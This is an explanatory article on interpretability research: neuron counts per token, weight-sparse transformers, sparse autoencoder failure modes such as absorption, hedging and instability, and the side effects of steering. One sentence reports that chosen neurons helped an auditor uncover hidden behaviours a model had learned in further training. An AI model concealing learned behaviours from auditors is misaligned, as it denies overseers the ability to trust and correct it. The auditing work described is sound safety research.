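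Facts were also spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, but even a researcher who understood what each one contributed could find it hard to say which ones the answer depended on.

### The share falls while the number rises

Tigges and colleagues studied weak activations in only one model, so their results cannot show a trend. A group that posts on LessWrong as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

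Of these models, 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
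|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase could come from how the test defines the allowed damage. Larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. The loss is allowed to rise by 0.087 in a model that starts at 3.0, but by only 0.058 in one that starts at 2.0. Meeting this stricter absolute limit may require more neurons.

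A higher count also doesn't mean more interference between features, only that there is more to interpret on each token. Gemma 3 270M has 18 layers and a width of 640, while the 27B model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The number of neurons needed in an average layer therefore rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600, but the width rises more than eightfold. If each of these neurons stood for one feature and their directions were random, readings in the larger model would have slightly less interference.

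The replication also qualifies the 92.2% figure, which covers only neurons in the experts that the router chooses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons are counted, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

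Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can also seem more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to it. If an expert receives mostly French text, its neurons will appear to respond only to French. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens by similarity with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective within these groups. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the grouping, though inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

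### How both sides can be right

Cammarata's 90% figure is about individual neurons, while the inneratom-ai counts measure how many neurons a prediction involves, so the two are compatible. Even if every neuron the largest Gemma 3 model needed for a single token had a correct label, someone reading one label per second would take more than three days to read them all, and would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

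A small share of unexplained neurons also amounts to a large number. If Cammarata's estimate of 2–4% applied to the neurons active on each token, a model that needs 14,000 would have 280 to 560 unexplained neurons, and one that needs 286,000 would have about 5,700 to 11,400. The calculation uses a percentage from Qwen3-32B, and the strongest neurons may be easier to understand than the rest. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% claim with their own labelling study.

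Some of the objections to Cammarata's essay concern this gap between reading neurons and understanding a model. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

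A researcher who wants to explain one behaviour may not need to understand every active neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of SAE latents. Neurons can also be useful without a full explanation of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that a model had learned in further training.

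### Training a model to have cleaner neurons

A developer can train a model in which each behaviour involves fewer neurons, instead of interpreting the neurons of an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

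They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which shows that the model relied on it.

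The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

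Another circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text to track how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for an interpretation than fitting a label to examples the researcher has already seen.

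In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at prediction. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, so in this setting a larger model was easier to interpret. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Some neurons also remained polysemantic, especially in the circuits for harder tasks.

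*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which is not true of ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make a line of code end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used an ordinary model with only four layers.

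## Can sparse autoencoders separate entangled features, and does model size matter?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can separate many features that share neurons, but they work less well on features that tend to occur together. They may merge such features or mask one with another. Some of the observed overlap between latents therefore comes from the SAE rather than the model.

The size of the SAE's dictionary and the size of the language model both matter. Studying a larger model changes the activations that the SAE has to reconstruct. Most experiments vary the dictionary size, and those that vary the model size often change the dictionary as well, so the effect of model size is hard to isolate.

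### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a latent for a broad concept often splits into several narrower ones. A latent for mathematics might split into one for algebra and one for geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a simple case in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. One latent responded to tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and another to those that start with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

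Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along direction p and the word "short" along direction s, and that the two directions have length one and are at right angles. On the word "short" both features are active, so the activation is p + s. An SAE with one latent per feature rebuilds it with two latents at value 1, and the sparsity term in its loss is

λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ

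The SAE can lower this penalty by giving the "short" latent the direction p + s, which has a length of 1.41. That latent now reconstructs the activation alone, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent has to stay off for "short", so its encoder can take the dot product of the activation with p − s, which is 1 for other words that begin with S and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the "starts with S" latent has an exception that isn't in its label.

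Chanin and colleagues found this exception in Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one latent fired on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

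They also reproduced absorption in a small artificial dataset with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The original features had no geometric entanglement, so the overlap between the latents came entirely from the SAE. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not remove it.

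### Hedging in small dictionaries

A small dictionary creates a different problem, called hedging (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*). If an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, it can reduce its error by mixing a feature without its own latent into the latent of a related feature.

Suppose 30% of activations contain only a feature for music, 10% contain music together with a feature for jazz, and the rest contain neither. The two features again have directions of length one at right angles. If the SAE has a single latent and points it along music, it misses the jazz part of one activation in ten, so the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the latent 17 degrees towards jazz makes the reconstruction of music slightly worse and that of jazz better, and the average error falls to about 0.07. The latent then has a cosine of 0.29 with jazz, so steering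 with this "music" latent would also push the model towards jazz.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example. Jazz never occurs without music, so including some jazz in the latent doesn't make it fire more often. If two features occur together less often than chance, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of the missing one. The latent contains only its own feature if the two occur independently. This can also happen if they occur together only slightly more often than chance and the sparsity penalty is strong enough.

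To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should move as they lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would show. In Gemma 2 2B, they tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging declined as the dictionary grew and was far greater at 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero.

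Changing the dictionary size therefore reduces one error but increases the other. A larger dictionary hedges less but absorbs more, because its more specific latents can fire in place of general ones. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, so that the general latents still cover the specific cases. But that first part is in effect a small dictionary, so it hedges more. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each part counted in training, but both errors remained.

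### Features that form curves

The explanations of splitting, absorption and hedging are all based on the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Some features may instead form curved shapes, called feature manifolds. The hours of the day, for example, could lie around a circle, so that 11 p.m. is close to midnight. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines how an SAE divides its latents between feature manifolds and single-direction features.

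In one experiment, researchers trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point, but a point halfway between two of them needs both active at 0.71, for a total activation of 1.41. That total falls to 1.08 with eight evenly spaced latents and 1.01 with 24. Because each addition lowers the sparsity penalty, the SAE covers the circle with more and more latents. These extra latents divide the same feature into smaller arcs without revealing new ones.

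This could stop an SAE from finding rare features, because a rare feature reduces the loss only on the few tokens where it occurs. To see how serious the effect could be, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, the number found grows only as

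N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause the problem. In one simulation, where the most common feature was curved and all the others were ordinary, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this, because α and β are unknown for language models. The result also depends on the shape of the feature. When the artificial features could vary in strength as well as position, the SAEs did not keep using more latents to cover them, and the loss soon stopped improving. If features in language models vary in the same way, curved ones may do little harm. But until researchers know which shapes are realistic, the number of latents in a dictionary is a poor guide to the number of features in the model.

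### Do repeated runs find the same latents?

If an SAE discovers a model's own features, training it again should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, or seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if both matchings included it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

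By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model using that label recognised the relevant passages well. Its nearest counterpart in another SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A sensible label therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the same latent.

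Most of the tests used TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active latents for each token and set the others to zero. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity instead had more latents in common. The percentage of shared latents fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

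The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows how many latents in the Gemma 2 2B SAEs had a match in the reference by the same strict standard.

| Training tokens | Penalty-trained SAE | BatchTopK SAE (a variant of TopK) |
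|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The SAEs' reconstructions were already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens, long before most of the latents matched. Label scores did not rise consistently with more data, and some SAEs scored higher with less. Weaker matches could be meaningless. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

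Despite these differences, the SAEs may have found related structure. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Ghosh and colleagues summarise, found that unstable latents cluster in small subspaces that recur from one run to the next. For example, two SAEs might recover the same plane but represent it with different pairs of directions. Each latent would then be somewhat arbitrary, even though the plane is part of the model's structure.

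Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents in crowded regions, where many directions lie close together, tend to be more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent from Pythia-70M, choosing the more crowded one identified the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% when using how often the latents fired.

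A latent in a crowded region might match one from another run only because more candidates are nearby, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents also fired on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-closest match, so overlap between latents is not a sign that they are accidents of one run. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every training run has to represent.

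Stability also doesn't show that a latent is correct. The training objective encourages absorption and hedging in every run, so two runs can produce the same distorted latent. The SAEs in the crowding study also saw their training data in the same order, which makes matches more likely.

### Good labels on a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores for automated labels of SAE latents measure learned features. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its latents should be much harder to explain if the scores measure learned features.

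The scores were often similar. On the "fuzzing" test, which checks labels against marked tokens, the results for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that kept the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with new noise every time the token appeared.

The control suggests that a random network's activations contain a recognisable trace of a word such as "Tuesday" because the network still receives a consistent input vector for it. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to label even though the network has no concept of a weekday. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, a difference that the label scores did not reflect. This wider range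 fits the idea that those latents represent more abstract features.

The SAE itself may not need much training to score well. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who kept the SAE's directions near their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Average scores can also hide problems in the latents that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and grouped latents by their share of the total activity. They gave a judge model a latent's label and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly each activated the latent. The judge ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares and 64.1% of the time for the others, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap between the two groups is small, but it appeared in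 about two-thirds of the SAEs.

The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, meaning other latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with theirs. Zhang and Wang describe a pair in Pythia-160M in which one latent fires after "the" and the other after possessives such as "whose". The two rarely fire together, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the activations changed the model's predictions similarly. A researcher who read only the labels would think they were two separate features. The duplication resembles what Kumar and colleagues call fractured representation, but here the fracture may be in the SAE rather than the model.

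### The case for atomic features

These findings have led many researchers to doubt that SAEs can find a single correct set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes and finds that some latents in the larger ones resemble latents in the smaller ones, while others capture information that the smaller ones missed. The paper also uses a second SAE to break the latents' directions into simpler, interpretable parts. It concludes that a larger dictionary is unlikely to provide the right units for every purpose.

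In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that such a set of units may exist after all, and that larger dictionaries recover more of it. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed set of directions, called atoms, and that only a limited number are active at once. Atoms may overlap as long as every small group of them stays distinguishable.

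They proved that the set of atoms is then unique in a strong sense, as long as the atoms occur in enough different combinations. Any smaller dictionary that still rebuilds every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once. Similarly, if you saw a tree beside a sidewalk every day, you might invent a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk". The word would save effort until you needed to describe a tree in a field. You would then have to say "tree beside a sidewalk, without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

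Real dictionaries are too small to contain every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second result, the recovery principle. If an SAE allows the right number of active latents, a dictionary of m latents recovers the most common atoms, and a larger dictionary recovers those and more. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered if it occurs often enough compared with all the atoms beyond the m most common ones combined. This guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², a dictionary ten times as large is guaranteed to recover only about three times as many atoms. The simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guarantee requires.

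The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different texts will share latents for concepts common in both, and that a large enough dictionary will contain both general and specific latents. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions by training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search.

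About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually almost none did, so similarity between the texts cannot explain all the agreement between SAEs.

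They tested the last prediction on concepts with a known hierarchy, including the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. On average, the two largest dictionaries were best at recovering every level. The table shows how often the general latent for "starts with a" in Google's embedding model fired on words with four different beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
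|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, the general latent had stopped firing on most of those words, and separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired instead, as in earlier reports of splitting and absorption. With 131,072, the specific latents remained, but the general latent fired on nearly all the words again.

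Peng and colleagues explain the sequence with atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has only one latent, that latent is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat". With two latents, the best pair is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent.

In the middle case, the latents look more entangled than the model is. If the three atoms have length one and are at right angles, the directions for "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" have a cosine of 0.5. The researchers found a similar effect in the latents for words beginning with "a". The typical cosine between these latents was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents and 0.008 in the largest dictionary, so the geometric entanglement measured in the smaller dictionary nearly disappears in the largest.

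This is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds. Absorption and hedging change with dictionary size, so a latent that survives a 32-fold increase is less likely to be a product of either. But only about 2,900 latents from the smaller dictionary survive, equal to 2% of the largest dictionary, and they are weak evidence about the rest. Under the theory, the most common atoms should be stable and the rare ones should not, which could also explain why Paulo and Belrose found a smaller percentage of shared latents in larger dictionaries, though the number of shared latents can still rise.

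The number of latents an SAE allows to be active also matters. In the main experiments, it rose from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the general latents no longer disappeared and returned. Splitting in those dictionaries may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

This helps explain the conflict with the absorption experiments. In the "short" example, an SAE with a sparsity penalty always reduces that penalty by using one latent instead of two. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so absorption helps it only if the freed slot is needed for another latent. Chanin and colleagues varied sparsity without eliminating absorption, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different kind of model.

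The main gap is that neither embedding model produces text, and each represents a whole passage in one vector. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of language models next. Finding lasting latents there would support the theory, but it would still not prove that every feature is an atom.

### What happens as the model grows?

An early study by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active latents is fixed, according to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025). This may be because larger models have more features, or because their wider activations have more dimensions to reconstruct. Extra latents can also lower the error by covering curved features, without representing anything new. Because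 the result is about reconstruction, it doesn't show whether features in larger models are more entangled.

When the number of active latents is not fixed, reconstruction can instead be better for larger models. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports this pattern in three ready-made SAEs, one each for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The share of latents active at once was more than 100 times as high in the Gemma SAE as in the Pythia SAE, and the paper attributes the better reconstruction to this difference.

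Comparisons of stability have similar problems. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, compared with 42% for Pythia-160M. But the Llama dictionaries were four times as large, and larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage of their latents even on the same model.

Lim and colleagues studied four models, using dictionaries 16 times as wide as the model and allowing 64 active latents. They compared only decoder directions and counted a latent as stable if it had a close match in each of two other runs. This is a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's, so Lim and colleagues' percentages are higher.

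| Model | Dictionary size | Training tokens | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 1 billion | 64% |
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 1 billion | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 500 million | 56% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 500 million | 57% |

There is no clear trend with size. The largest model has the lowest figure, but its SAEs were trained on half as much data as those for the other Pythia models, and more training makes latents more stable. GPT-2 Small, which is close to Pythia-160M in size, has almost the same figure as the largest model after the same shorter training.

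Label scores did rise with model size in the experiments by Heap and colleagues, which covered a much wider range of sizes. They rose for the random models too, so the increase can't show that larger models learn cleaner features. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the model's width, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in a larger dictionary are more specific and therefore easier to label. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also narrower at larger sizes, so a high score for a larger model is weaker evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned.

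Using the same dictionary size for every model would not make the comparison fair either. Suppose a small model has 100,000 features and a large one has 10 million. A dictionary of 65,536 latents could give a latent to about two-thirds of the small model's features, but to fewer than 1% of the large model's. The large model's SAE would have to merge or leave out far more features, so its latents could look more entangled even if the model's features overlapped less. A better test would train SAEs on each model with several dictionary sizes and several limits on active latents, and track the same concepts across all of them. If a concept's latent still overlapped with others after the dictionary had stopped improving, the overlap would more likely come from the model than from the SAE.

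## Does changing one feature change only one thing?

Even when a latent has an accurate label and reappears in every training run, a researcher may be unable to change the labelled concept without changing others. Most steering experiments would not reveal these side effects, because they measure only the concept they are meant to change. Finding them requires measuring several concepts at once.

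### Swapping one fact about a city

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether interpretability methods can change one fact about a city, person or object without changing the others. For example, they gave Llama 2 7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced the part of the activation that a method had identified as the continent with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. They made the same replacement while the model completed "People in Paris speak". If the method has isolated the continent, the model should answer "Asia" to the first prompt and still answer "French" to the second.

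The benchmark's score is the average of two percentages: how often the intended fact changes to the new value, and how often the other facts stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would never change the intended fact and never disturb the others.

On entities the methods had not seen, SAE latents scored 48.6%, no better than doing nothing, perhaps partly because this SAE's reconstruction errors entered the model along with each change. The best method scored 60.1%. It learned a set of directions through training on such swaps, with a penalty for disturbing other facts.

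Some pairs of facts were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. The change in language may be a sensible inference from the change in country rather than a failure, since people in Paris would probably speak Japanese if the city were in Japan.

### Sentences with four labels

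A test is easier to interpret if its concepts have no strong reason to change together. Mueller and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, used a set of grammar rules to generate about 382,000 sentences. Each sentence had four labels:

| Concept | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
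| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

For instance, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The researchers ran such sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, then trained several kinds of SAE and a set of probes on the activations.

They also controlled how often two labels occurred together. In some versions of the training data, sentences about science were no more likely than others to be positive. In other versions, the two labels had a correlation of 0.9 or always occurred together. This changed what the SAEs and probes could learn, but it did not change the language models, which kept whatever associations they had learned from ordinary text.

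Mueller and colleagues first measured how well single latents tracked the labels. For each value, such as "past tense", they found the latent whose activity correlated with it most strongly, and then averaged these correlations. A score of 1 would mean that every value had a latent that tracked it perfectly, and the SAEs scored well below that. Probes did considerably better until the correlation between labels reached about 0.9.

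A latent could correlate weakly with its concept because it also responds to other concepts, or because it covers only part of its own. To tell these apart, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the labels from all the latents and recorded how much each latent contributed to predicting each concept. Suppose r₁ to r₄ are the shares of a latent's importance that go to the four concepts. Its disentanglement score is then

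D = 1 + r₁ log₄ r₁ + r₂ log₄ r₂ + r₃ log₄ r₃ + r₄ log₄ r₄

A latent gets a score of 1 if it helps predict only tense, 0.5 if it is equally important for tense and voice, and 0 if it is equally important for all four.

Most SAE latents were informative about only one concept, and they scored higher on this measure than the models' original activations. The latents also kept nearly all the information about the labels, in a form that simple classifiers could use. Their weakness was that they split concepts up, so a probe usually needed about ten latents to predict a concept as well as it could.

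These results suggested that steering would be selective. The researchers expected any failures to occur because one latent out of ten had too little effect on its concept, not because it changed other concepts.

### The latents moved other concepts too

To test this, they took the latent that correlated best with each value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes at the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. For a probability p, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), so an increase of 1 raises a probability of 50% to about 73%.

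Steering a latent usually increased the log-odds of its own concept, as intended, but it also changed many unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues summarised this with a selectivity score:

selectivity = size of the change in the target / total size of the changes in other concepts

Suppose steering a "science" latent raises the log-odds of science by 4. It also raises positive sentiment by 3, lowers past tense by 3 and raises passive voice by 2. The selectivity is 4/(3+3+2), or 0.5. Changes in the other domains don't count, because a sentence that becomes more scientific should become less like news or fantasy.

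The table shows the average selectivity for three kinds of SAE. A shift SAE learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences instead of from single activations.

| SAE | Correlation between labels | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
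| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1. A score of 1 is hard to reach because the denominator adds up changes in three other concepts. If steering changed seven other values by a fifth as much as the target, the score would be 0.71. But a score of 0.25 means the changes in other concepts add up to four times the change in the target. Some latents were much more selective, and the best one, from a shift SAE for Pythia-70M, scored 1.29.

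The side effects looked much the same whether the correlation between labels in the SAE's training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so correlated labels were not the main cause. A possible cause is that the latents that detect a concept in the input, such as positive sentiment, are often not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues that found almost no overlap between the two groups.

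The experiment provides little evidence about model size. Gemma 2 2B had lower selectivity than Pythia-70M in four of the six comparisons and higher selectivity in the other two. Neither model is large, and they differ in model family and training data as well as size.

The effects in ordinary use could also be smaller or larger than those measured. The researchers measured concepts with probes rather than by examining the steered model's output. A probe that is accurate on normal activations may be less accurate when a latent is set to five times its maximum. The generated sentences are much less varied than real text.

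### Why separate features can have shared effects

The side effects do not seem to come from latents interfering with one another. Mueller and colleagues steered two latents separately, added up the effects, and compared the total with the effect of steering both at once. The two matched almost exactly. For the science and positive-sentiment values they examined, the summed effects explained between 98% and 100% of the variation in the actual effects in both models.

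The researchers call such latents disjoint, meaning that they act on separate subspaces and do not interact. Disjoint latents can still affect the same concepts. Suppose two latents have the following effects on the log-odds:

| Steering | Science | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Science" latent | +3 | +1 |
| "Positive" latent | +0.5 | +2 |
| Both latents | +3.5 | +3 |

The effects add up perfectly, so neither latent alters what the other does. But each of them changes both concepts.

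This can happen even if the latents' directions are at right angles. Let u be the direction of the "science" latent and v the direction of the "positive" latent, both of length one. Suppose that the later layers compute sentiment from an activation x as

sentiment = 0.5(u · x) + 1(v · x)

Adding 2u to the activation then raises the sentiment by 1, although u has no component along v. The model may have learned to treat scientific language as slightly positive. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.3, pushing along one feature affected another because their directions overlapped. Here the directions are orthogonal, but the later layers use both to compute sentiment.

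Measuring the angle between u and v would not reveal this side effect, nor would checking whether the latents interact. To see it, a researcher has to change one latent and measure the other concept. Similarly, two circuits with no components in common could still push the output in the same direction.

Additive effects are useful in practice because they are predictable. If the effects in the table also grow in proportion to the push, a researcher could steer the "science" latent at full strength and the "positive" latent at minus half strength. Science would rise by 3 − 0.25 = 2.75, and sentiment would stay the same (1 − 1 = 0). This cancels only the side effects that the researcher has measured, and the correction could itself affect an unmeasured concept.

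### Related meanings move together

Side effects are easier to anticipate when concepts are related in meaning. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) studied 28 scales such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. They found a direction for each scale by taking ten pairs of opposites, subtracting one word's input vector from the other's, and averaging the differences. They compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on the same scales.

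In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The directions overlapped most for scales on which people's ratings also tended to agree. For example, people who describe something as soft also tend to describe it as kind. Across all pairs of scales, the cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between people's ratings in the survey.

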